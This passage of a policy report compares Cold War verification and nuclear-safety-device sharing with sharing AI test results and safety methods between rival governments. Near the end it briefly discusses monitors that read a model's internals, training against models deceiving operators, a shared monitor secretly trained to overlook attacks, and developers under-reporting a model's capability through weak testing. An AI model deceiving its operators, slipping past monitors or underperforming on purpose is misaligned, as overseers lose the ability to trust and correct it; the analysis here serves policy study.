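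Better satellites made it possible to monitor the 1972 agreement, but the Soviet Union also had a better reason to sign than in 1964. It was well behind in missiles then, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. By 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

### How the 1992 treaty limited the leak

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, and the United States, Canada, Russia and most other European countries signed a treaty in March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Unarmed aircraft could photograph any part of a member's territory, including military bases.

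The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) describes how negotiators controlled what the flights would reveal. The treaty capped the number of flights each country had to accept, based roughly on its size. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus, which counted as one country. In the opening period, Russia and Belarus could make only 4 flights over the United States, while other members could make 28 over Russia and Belarus, 8 of them American.

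Negotiators also limited how much detail each kind of sensor could record.

| Sensor | Finest detail allowed | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 centimetres | To tell a tank from a truck without revealing the model of tank |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres | Soviet concern that sharper images would help an enemy plan an attack |
| Radar | 3 metres | American concern about exporting advanced radar technology |

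A tank about 7 metres long is about 23 times as long as the smallest detail visible in the photographs, but only about twice as long as the smallest detail visible in the radar images. Members could therefore use the cameras to count each other's tanks but not to study the tanks' equipment.

The radar limit, by contrast, was meant to protect technical know-how. The treaty required all sensors to be commercially available to every member, so American officials worried that a better radar would give away know-how. The Defense Nuclear Agency therefore had to develop a radar that was reliable but whose performance was low enough to allow export.

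A visiting aircraft could have used hidden equipment to get around these limits, so the host country could inspect it and demand a demonstration flight to check the sensors. Host officials flew on the mission, and the crew could not transmit any data before landing. The host could also insist that the visitors use one of its own aircraft, known as the taxi option. Visitors gave 72 hours' notice before arriving, then waited 24 hours after submitting their route. American officials planned to use this time to warn military sites and defence companies, which could move sensitive equipment indoors.

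Under the Open Skies Treaty, the host country received a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. NATO had at first opposed this sharing because it feared that Warsaw Pact countries would learn how well Western sensors worked and get better at hiding things from them. The objection no longer applied once negotiators had fixed the sensors' capabilities in advance, because every country could then calculate what a flight would record. Governments sharing AI test results face a similar risk, because a report that a test caught a particular dangerous behaviour also reveals what the sender's tests can detect.

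The Senate committee expected American flights to yield little new information, and flights over the United States to reveal little or no sensitive defence information beyond what the government was prepared to show. Countries without their own satellites would benefit most. By 1992 the two largest powers could accept Open Skies partly because they would learn little new from it, whereas in 1955 it would have transformed what Washington knew about the Soviet Union.

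### American complaints and Russia's exit

By October 2019, members had flown 1,500 missions. The Congressional Research Service, citing the State Department, reports that the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. But senior American officers had come to see the Russian flights as a threat.

The dispute was mainly about new cameras. Russia began replacing film with digital cameras in 2014, and in 2016 it asked to use them on flights over the United States. Brookings' *The case for open skies* quotes Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, telling Congress that year that digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on critical infrastructure. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo alleged that Russia appeared to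 be using the images to help target infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*.

Defenders of the treaty replied that the new cameras had to meet the same 30-centimetre limit as the old ones. Woolf (2019) told Congress in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* that the technology was unclassified and on sale to anyone, and that the United States could adopt it too. Commercial satellites already took sharper pictures. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces, had also said that the flights affected his command no more than they had since 2002 (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"*, 2015). But a few months later he told Congress he was concerned that the flights might reveal information about infrastructure.

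Haney's two statements are compatible because the first was about nuclear forces and the second was about the country's infrastructure. Digital images are also easier to process and combine with other data, so the same resolution may be more useful than it was in 1992. But the critics never showed publicly that Russia had learned anything from the flights that it could not have bought from a satellite company.

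The United States had other complaints besides the leak. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. It had also closed a strip along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 it refused a flight over a large military exercise. The United States retaliated with its own restrictions, including on flights over Hawaii. Woolf reports that supporters of the treaty thought these disputes too limited to justify leaving. The United States was also struggling to carry out its own flights. Its aircraft were nearly 60 years old and completed only 64% of their scheduled flights over Russia in 2017.

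The American withdrawal took effect in November 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*, Russia then said it would stay only if the remaining members guaranteed in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States and would not block flights over American bases in Europe. Russia did not receive the guarantees and left on 18 December 2021.

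Russia repeated Bulganin's 1955 complaint about American bases abroad. Its other demand concerned the sharing of imagery, which had helped make the treaty attractive to smaller countries. Washington could now receive pictures of Russia from its allies while its own territory was closed to Russian aircraft. The United States had its own satellites and would probably have learned little from these pictures, so the lack of reciprocity may have bothered Moscow more than the loss of secrets.

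### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

Soviet negotiators had argued that compulsory inspections were espionage because they would expose information unrelated to test-ban compliance. By 1963, however, Moscow had accepted three inspections in principle, while Washington wanted seven. Four more inspections would have exposed more, but it is hard to see why three were tolerable and seven were not. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Later that year they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere,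 under water and in space but still allowed them underground.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that neither number of inspections, seven or three, came from a technical calculation. A hypothetical example shows why such a calculation would have been hard. Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 14% chance of finding it with seven visits and a 6% chance with three. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites, but seven visits would still not guarantee success. Whether 14% is enough depends on how much a secret test would help the cheater and how much the cheater would lose if caught.

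Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Unlike Coe and Vaynman, she argues that agreements fail because technical evidence only narrows the range of reasonable positions. Politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and opponents of an agreement can use real uncertainty to keep raising the standard. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it depended on the geology, the construction work and the cheater's ability to hide other signs. Opponents assumed all of this would go well for the cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

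If Gallagher is right, an agreement can fail even when inspections put no important secrets at risk, because its opponents will never regard the monitoring as good enough. Better instruments or more discreet inspections may not persuade them.

### Missile test data

During a test flight, instruments on a missile measure things like its acceleration and fuel consumption. The missile is usually destroyed, so it sends the readings to the ground by radio. Engineers need this data, called telemetry, to find out whether the missile worked, but a rival with antennas in the right place can record the same signal. Telemetry is the closest Cold War parallel to an AI evaluation result, since both are a developer's own measurements of what a new system can do.

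A rival can use a few readings from a missile test to estimate the missile's payload. Suppose the rival knows that the final stage produces 200,000 newtons of thrust. If an onboard instrument shows an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, the engine must be pushing 200,000/50, or 4,000, kilograms. Subtracting the mass of the empty stage gives the rival a good estimate of the payload, and therefore of how many warheads the missile could carry.

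Estimates like this became important under SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its payload) differed from an older missile's by more than 5%. Telemetry was one of the best ways to check. The treaty let both sides encrypt their test data unless doing so would impede verification.

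The two governments could not agree on which data the exception covered. American officials did not want to say exactly what they needed, because that would have helped the Soviet Union work out what the United States could already intercept and decode. The United States never ratified the treaty, although both sides said they would respect its limits. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking its commitment by encrypting too much test data.

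The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, replaced this vague rule with a broad duty to share test data. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from its long-range missile tests and, with limited exceptions, could not encrypt it. After each flight, it had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles and the number of warheads assigned to each type, so both sides needed the data to check compliance.

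New START, signed in 2010, required much less telemetry sharing than START. The two countries would exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five each per year, and each country could choose which of its own launches to share. The treaty did not renew START's general ban on encryption. It also did not limit throw-weight, as START had, so neither side needed telemetry to verify compliance. Russia had another reason to want a narrower exchange. It was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly launching old ones, so it gave away more than it received under the earlier rules. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023.

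Rivals thus shared the most test data when they had agreed to limits that they could not verify without it. An exchange of AI evaluation results without any limit on AI would be closer to New START. Each government would probably choose what to share, and the one testing more new systems would reveal more. Under START, each side also had to explain how to read its recordings. Readers need the same kind of information to make sense of an AI test score, but sharing it makes the score more likely to leak know-how.

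### How often fear of exposure was the obstacle

Coe and Vaynman found signs of the transparency–security trade-off in virtually every arms negotiation between the superpowers, though the trade-off did not necessarily decide the outcome of each one.

Their best evidence that the fear was genuine is that states' willingness to accept inspections varied with the secrets at stake. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959 while rejecting them at home, so it did not object to inspectors on principle. The more open United States also resisted when its own secrets were at risk. In 1984 American intelligence agencies, military chiefs and the State Department opposed a chemical weapons proposal that would have opened every government facility to inspectors. In 1991, according to research that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of biological weapons,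 mainly to protect its defensive programme.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered missiles that travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. During negotiations in the early 1980s, the United States called for inspections at any time and in any place. American officials eventually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Critics called the American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether.

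The treaty, signed in 1987, did not include unlimited inspections. Negotiators found a narrower solution for a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could check those dimensions without anyone opening the missile's container. Soviet officials later complained that the device's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

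Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also helped. His government decided that it had exaggerated the danger from inspectors. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but his political colleagues overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had largely been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

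Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that Soviet leaders had come to see the trade-off as mild. It also supports the rival explanation. If generals opposed inspections to protect their own reputations, some of what looked like concern for national security was domestic politics.

Coe and Vaynman have an answer to Gallagher. They argue that without the trade-off, the superpowers could have adopted whatever level of monitoring the most sceptical politicians demanded. On their account, domestic opposition blocked agreements only because monitoring that strict would have exposed too much. This is persuasive if some level of monitoring would have satisfied the sceptics, but it fails if they opposed the agreements for other reasons and would have found fault with any inspection system.

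Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes asked for inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. According to Perkovich, a similar calculation lay behind the American offer in 1981 to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles. Appearing willing to negotiate made it easier to get money from Congress for new weapons. Gorbachev later surprised Washington by accepting the offer.

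Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that rivals must want an agreement before they have any reason to dispute inspections. The superpowers became more interested in one after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed them how dangerous an uncontrolled confrontation could be. Weisiger sees no comparable shock pushing today's governments towards negotiation.

The Cold War record cannot show what share of failures the fear of exposure caused. The evidence that this fear mattered is strongest in the INF talks, where a less revealing kind of inspection helped produce an agreement, and weakest in the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven. The fear was common and often sincere, but it was also a convenient excuse for governments that did not want a deal.

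### Photographs and test scores

Daley, who applies this history to AI, regards it more as a guide to working out what monitoring would reveal, and to whom, than as a guide to strategy. Rivals in AI may have less reason to cooperate than the nuclear powers did, because a state that expected a lasting monopoly from AI might have no interest in restraint.

Tank factories and missile silos take a long time to build and stay where they are, so an aerial photograph of one remains useful for months or years. An AI test score describes software that its developer can change within weeks by training it further or giving it better tools. A leaked score therefore loses its value to a rival faster than a photograph does, but it also stops reassuring the rival sooner. Governments that wanted lasting reassurance would have to keep exchanging results, which would also reveal their rate of progress.

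Open Skies also let each side collect its own evidence. The visiting crew took the photographs with a camera that both sides had checked, whereas a government that receives an AI test score usually has to trust the developer that produced it. Missile telemetry is closer to a test score because it comes from the tester's own instruments, but a rival could check it against radar tracking of the missile. A developer can make an AI model look weaker by testing it badly, and outsiders without access to the model would struggle to notice.

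Negotiators could limit camera resolution to 30 centimetres, but not what analysts would later infer from the pictures. This was the main American objection to digital cameras, and it applies more strongly to AI. Daley warns that governments have to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with future analytical systems, as well as what it can learn today. If states respond by sharing less, their rivals will be less certain that they are complying and may demand more access, which revives the fear of espionage.

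The 1992 treaty was easier for the largest powers to accept because their satellites already showed them most of what the aircraft would see. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that is already public, since a rival can test it independently and sharing results gives away relatively little. A rival has no such independent access to an unreleased model, so an exchange of test results would resemble Eisenhower's offer more than the 1992 treaty.

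## When the United States shared or withheld nuclear safety devices

Cold War inspections and test data exposed a state's own weapons. The United States also had to decide several times whether to teach another nuclear power how to keep its weapons under control. These decisions resemble the choice of whether to share AI safety techniques, because the main danger was that know-how would leak.

### Coded locks and flight sensors

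A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code, so an officer who has physical possession of a weapon cannot use it on his own authority. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John F. Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for allied forces.

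An environmental sensing device guards against a different failure by keeping the arming circuit inactive until the weapon is subjected to the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a truck does not meet those conditions, so its arming circuit stays inactive.

Modern American weapons combine the two ideas. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, describes two strong switches that isolate the firing system from electricity. One opens only when a person enters a signal that the weapon does not store, and the other only when a signal shows that the weapon is following its expected path. In a fire or crash, nearby "weaklinks" fail and disable the weapon before the strong switches can give way. The standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

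A state has a selfish reason to want its enemy to have these devices. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders, it would probably have hit the United States or an allied country. An accidental explosion on Soviet soil might have looked like the start of an American attack. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate, so sharing one seems to carry little military risk.

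### Ding's explanation

But the United States gave this help only sometimes. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain why in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which uses archives and interviews to compare four cases.

| Recipient | Period | American decision | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Shared basic devices | The idea was enough |
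| China | 1990–99 | Withheld complex devices | Too little contact between engineers |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Withheld complex devices | Too little contact between engineers |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Shared complex devices | Regular contact between engineers |

Ding's theory starts with how complex the device is. A government can explain a simple lock in one sentence, such as "put a coded switch in the arming circuit and keep the code with a higher authority," and competent engineers can work out the rest. A complex device is harder to share because it depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down and usually learn by working together.

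Sharing a complex device also exposes the weapon around it, so both sides have something to lose. Suppose a missile accelerates at 50 metres per second squared for a minute. Its designers might set the flight sensor to require at least 40 metres per second squared for half a minute. A foreign adviser would have to know how the missile flies to check that setting, and would have to see how the warhead fires to check the wiring. Explaining the American version instead would expose the American weapon.

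According to Ding, regular contact between engineers reduces this problem. Engineers who have worked together know roughly what the other side already understands and which subjects to avoid. An American could ask a Russian colleague whether anyone had tested a switch at the temperature of a jet-fuel fire. The question would point to a possible weakness without describing how the American switch works. It would also seem less like spying if it came from a familiar colleague rather than a stranger.

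### A speech for Moscow and an agreement with Russia

The Kennedy administration could tell the Soviet Union about its locks in public without revealing anything about warhead design. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Soviet officials could learn from the speech, without drawings or hardware, that the United States thought such locks worthwhile and had found a way to make them. It is harder to say how much difference the speech made, since Soviet engineers might have thought of a coded switch themselves.

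Cooperation with Russia in the 1990s was much closer. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and American officials feared that Russia would lose control of weapons, materials or scientists. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together in 1992. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Surety Technology Symposia 1993-1994*, David Nokes of Sandia National Laboratories took a proposal for cooperation on warhead safety to the Department of Energy in April 1993. Joint symposia followed, and the two governments signed a formal agreement in December 1994.

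Ding counts this as a case of sharing complex technology, but the terms were cautious. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994) allowed them to share only unclassified information. It covered safety during warhead dismantlement, the protection of warheads "through external means", and how to judge which information about warhead design was fit to publish. In an annex, the two governments stated that they did not expect to create or transmit significant intellectual property, apart from copyrights.

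These terms make it unlikely that the Americans officially gave Russia the inner workings of a modern PAL. But an agreement does not record everything engineers discuss, and the governments could agree to add subjects. The case is good evidence that rivals' engineers can work together on warhead safety for years, but weaker evidence that they can share devices built deep into a weapon.

The agreement also set rules for sensitive unclassified information. The sender had to mark it, and the recipient had to limit how many people saw it and could not pass it to a third country without consent. A joint committee that included both defence ministries approved the programme of exchanges by consensus. Either government could leave with six months' notice, but it still had to protect what it had received.

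Both sides also needed to benefit from the exchange. In a round table from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), a participant in the exchange recalled telling an American official that there would be suspicion if only one side benefited. Mutual benefit was easier to arrange with Russia than it would have been with China. Russia had inherited the experience of 715 Soviet nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 American tests, so each side had something to teach the other.

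### What happened with China

Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and led its effort to cooperate with Chinese weapons scientists. Readers can check Ding's account of China against Hecker's memoir, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

China asked for help with PALs well before the period Ding studies. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts gave him free access to the base and asked for help with PALs. Agnew passed the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

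Contact continued anyway. In 1988 a Chinese delegation to Los Alamos included Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Three of them worked in intelligence analysis, and their Chinese hosts knew the three were not full-fledged weapons scientists.

Yanliang Pan reports in The Foreign Service Journal that, besides learning how China handled its weapons, the visitors gathered information about the rock and depth of the test tunnels. This later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely. The geology matters because hard rock carries shock waves better than soft rock. Suppose that a tremor's magnitude rises by 0.75 whenever an explosion is ten times more powerful. If analysts misjudged the rock by enough to shift the magnitude by 0.3, they would get the bomb's power wrong by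 a factor of about 2.5. China, the weaker side, had thus given the United States the means to make a collateral inference of great value.

By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China protected its weapons mainly through strict procedures rather than safety features built into them. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point might set off a nuclear explosion. They also appeared not to use the less sensitive explosives that make such a detonation unlikely. Chinese scientists said they were interested in working together on warhead safety, and Hecker recommended it to the Energy Department as one of four subjects for cooperation.

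The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker recalls that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because it could not follow up the research they had discussed. In June 1998 American and Chinese experts demonstrated a system for guarding nuclear materials, but at a civilian institute.

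The programme ended in 1999, when a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). China broke off contact with the American laboratories. A separate American panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised the government to weigh the benefits of scientific contacts before ending them.

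### Whether contact was the cause

Hecker's account supports part of Ding's theory. The laboratories planned to build trust on easier subjects before approaching warhead safety, but they never got that far. American and Chinese weapons scientists had exchanged many visits but had done little joint technical work. Ding's mechanism requires the kind of working relationship that the Americans had with the Russians.

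But the relationship was weak partly because Washington limited it. Chinese scientists were eager to cooperate, and some contacts with Los Alamos went back to the 1970s. With Russia, the laboratories went from first contacts to a government agreement on warhead safety in under three years. If officials let engineers meet regularly only when the officials already favour cooperation, contact may be as much a sign of political approval as a cause of sharing.

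Hecker believes that Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons secrets than about how American laboratories trained scientists, tested computer codes and linked them to experiments. He argues that knowledge of how to run a laboratory could last forever, unlike information about a particular weapon, which soon goes out of date. The regular contact that lets engineers discuss safety discreetly is also a good way to pass on tacit knowledge, so a government could help a rival build a better weapons programme without releasing any secret documents.

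Work on warhead safety is hard to separate from work on better warheads. Chinese scientists told Hecker in October 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. According to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, China carried out a test that same week that helped prepare the way for missiles with several warheads. Zhang says the 1990s tests produced warheads that were smaller and lighter as well as safer. Safety can also conflict with making warheads smaller and lighter, because the safer explosives are heavier and take up more space. An adviser who helped China fit them into a small warhead would have been helping to design the warhead.

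It is also doubtful that the American refusal kept China from getting PALs. The 1994 Los Alamos paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with them. That was a guess, but Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories had been working together since 1992, and a Chinese official wrote in 2020 that they were still cooperating. The United States may have given up influence and insight into China's programme without preventing China from getting PALs.

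### Why recipients might refuse

A recipient has reason to be cautious even when the help is free. To get useful advice about a lock, it may have to explain where its existing controls are weak, and an enemy could use that information to sabotage its weapons. A finished device could also contain a backdoor, such as a hidden code that would let the supplier disable the weapon in a crisis.

This fear mattered in Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. It helped in areas such as physical security and training but withheld PALs. Pakistani officers suspected that American help was a way to locate or disable their arsenal. An American promise that a lock had no backdoor would not have removed that suspicion. Pakistan would have needed to inspect the lock in detail, which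 would have exposed American technology, or build its own from general advice.

Chinese objections after 1999 had much more to do with reputation than with the fear that exposure would reveal a secret. In the early 2000s, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in the George W. Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Chinese scientists told Hecker that the Cox accusations had humiliated them at home, because even friends and relatives believed that they had relied on stolen designs.

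### Proliferation, politics and riskier postures

Concern about proliferation explains the Pakistani case well. The Nonproliferation Treaty forbids helping non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons, and it counts a state as nuclear only if it tested a weapon before 1967. Pakistan was therefore a non-nuclear state under the treaty, regardless of any later tests. American help with its warheads might also have encouraged other countries to think that the world would eventually accept their bombs.

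The same explanation fits China less well. China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the ban on helping non-nuclear states did not apply to it. The agreement with Russia even reaffirmed both countries' commitment to the treaty. Officials who refused the Chinese request on treaty grounds may have read the treaty very strictly or wanted a respectable reason to say no. They had some cause to worry that China would pass technology on, because it was still giving nuclear assistance to Pakistan in the 1990s.

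Political risk explains the end of the Chinese programme better than Ding's theory does. Once newspapers were reporting Chinese spying at Los Alamos, few politicians would have defended a project to improve Chinese warheads. But hostility alone did not determine whether the United States shared safety devices. Kennedy's officials told the Soviet Union about PALs soon after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, while later officials withheld them from Pakistan when it was an American partner. However, a speech about a simple lock carried little political risk, so either the low risk or the lock's simplicity could explain the Soviet case.

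A third objection is that safety devices encourage governments to deploy weapons in riskier ways. A government that worries about theft or unauthorised use may store its warheads apart from its missiles. With reliable locks, it might be willing to assemble the weapons, disperse them among field units and keep them ready to fire. Locks and dispersal went together in Kennedy's order, which covered weapons that the United States had dispersed, or was about to disperse, among NATO commands.

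Whether the danger grows depends on how much the posture changes. Suppose that each weapon on alert has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of unauthorised use, and a lock cuts this to 1 in a million. A state with 20 weapons on alert starts with a total annual risk of about 1 in 5,000. If it puts 100 on alert because of the lock, the risk still halves, and it would need 200 on alert to cancel the benefit. But a lock doesn't prevent a leader from ordering an attack by mistake. This is more likely when weapons are ready to fire, because there is less time to check a false warning.

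The objection is strongest for a state like Pakistan, which is widely reported to have kept its warheads separate from its missiles. It was weaker for the Soviet Union in 1962, which was already building missiles that could be launched quickly. It cannot explain the whole pattern of sharing and withholding, because a lock could have encouraged a riskier posture in any of the four countries.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Russia in the 1990s had close contact with American engineers, but it was also a recognised nuclear power, comparatively friendly and in visible danger of losing control of its weapons. Any of these could have made Washington willing to help. The evidence comes mainly from the American side, and much of it about Chinese and Pakistani motives is second-hand. Hecker spent years trying to establish the exchange with China, so he has a stake in the view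 that it was worthwhile. Ding's theory is most useful for explaining how sharing works once a government has decided to allow it.

Later, in a Stanford University programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, American and Chinese experts discussed how terrorists might use nuclear or radioactive material and what a security system would have to do to stop them. Brandt and Hecker explain that this focus largely avoided worries about passing on intellectual property. They assumed that China could by then build whatever equipment it needed. Even this kind of contact is now mostly unofficial. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation, helped host an expert dialogue near Beijing in July 2026, and NTI (2026) reported that strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

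### Simple locks and integrated devices in AI

If Ding is right, the easiest AI safety methods to share are those a rival can use after learning only the general idea. One is a rule that an AI agent cannot take certain irreversible actions until two people approve. Another is a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. A government could describe either in a paragraph without revealing anything about its own models.

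Other methods look more like a flight sensor inside a warhead. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity has to fit that model, and a training method that stops a model from deceiving its operators may have to as well. Engineers who helped a rival make either one work might need to discuss how both sides' models were built. The rival might also distrust a ready-made monitor, since the sender could have trained it to overlook certain attacks.

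This sorting is a hypothesis that nobody has tested on exchanges between governments. AI differs from nuclear weapons because researchers publish much of their work and can copy software exactly, so a complicated method might spread with little personal contact. Some AI safety methods may also make a model more capable, whereas a nuclear lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

Drawing on the history of PALs, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit, but that it would be less risky to avoid technical cooperation and discuss subjects such as risk management protocols or incident reporting. RAND also sees value in early contact between experts, because later cooperation may depend on it. Hecker's evidence suggests that these early meetings could teach a rival something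 about how American laboratories work, even if they covered only procedures.

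## How much evaluation results reveal about a developer's lead

Sharing a test result mainly risks revealing how capable a developer's model is, unlike sharing a safety device, which mainly risks revealing know-how. A result can reveal more than the test's subject suggests, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others.

### Why results on different tests move together

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) first measured this pattern, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, on models that are now long out of date. They collected the scores of 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and looked for the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models. This average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and adding two more brought the figure to about 97%. They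 could also predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks, using a formula fitted only to weaker models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so the researchers estimated one capability figure for each model and one difficulty figure for each test, all on the same scale. Their formula is

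score = 1 / [1 + exp(−α(C − D))]

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty.

A rival can use this formula in reverse to estimate a model's capability from a reported score. Suppose a sender reports a score of 70% on a test with a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 4. The model's capability is then 2.5 + ln(0.7/0.3)/4, or about 2.7. The rival can use this figure to predict the model's score on a harder test that the sender never mentioned. If that test has a difficulty of 3 and the same α, the model should score about 24%.

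Real predictions are less exact. On tests with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Epoch AI has also compared pairs of tests using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same field, and 0.68 for tests in different fields.

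A simple calculation shows how much such a correlation helps a rival. Suppose the rival's estimate of a model's capability has a standard deviation of 10 points on some index, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies within 10 points of the estimate. The rival then learns a test score that has a correlation of 0.8 with the index. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation falls by 40%, to 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points. A second test with the same correlation and unrelated errors would reduce it to 4.7 points, and a third to 4.0, so the first few scores reduce the rival's uncertainty the most.

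This calculation overstates how much the test reveals if the rival already knows a lot. Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher when a sample covers many years, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Telling two leading models apart is harder. If the rival in the example had started with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same test would have cut it only to about 3.5, or by 12%.

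Companies also specialise. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses tests created since 2023, a single component explains only about half the variation in models' scores. A weaker second component distinguishes models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models typically are.

The analysis offers two explanations for the general pattern. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second is right, a rival could learn much less from the test scores of a military model trained for one purpose than from those of a commercial model.

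### Which safety tests track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether AI safety tests measure anything different from general ability. The researchers gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests, then calculated its rank correlation with the scores on each safety test. Higher safety scores always meant safer models, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The last column below shows the earlier calculation applied to their results, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones.

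| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability | Cut in a rival's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | 52% |
| Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 | 49% |
| Knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −0.81 | 41% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 43% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 42% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | 26% |
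| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.28 to −0.43 | 4–10% |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 | 4–7% |

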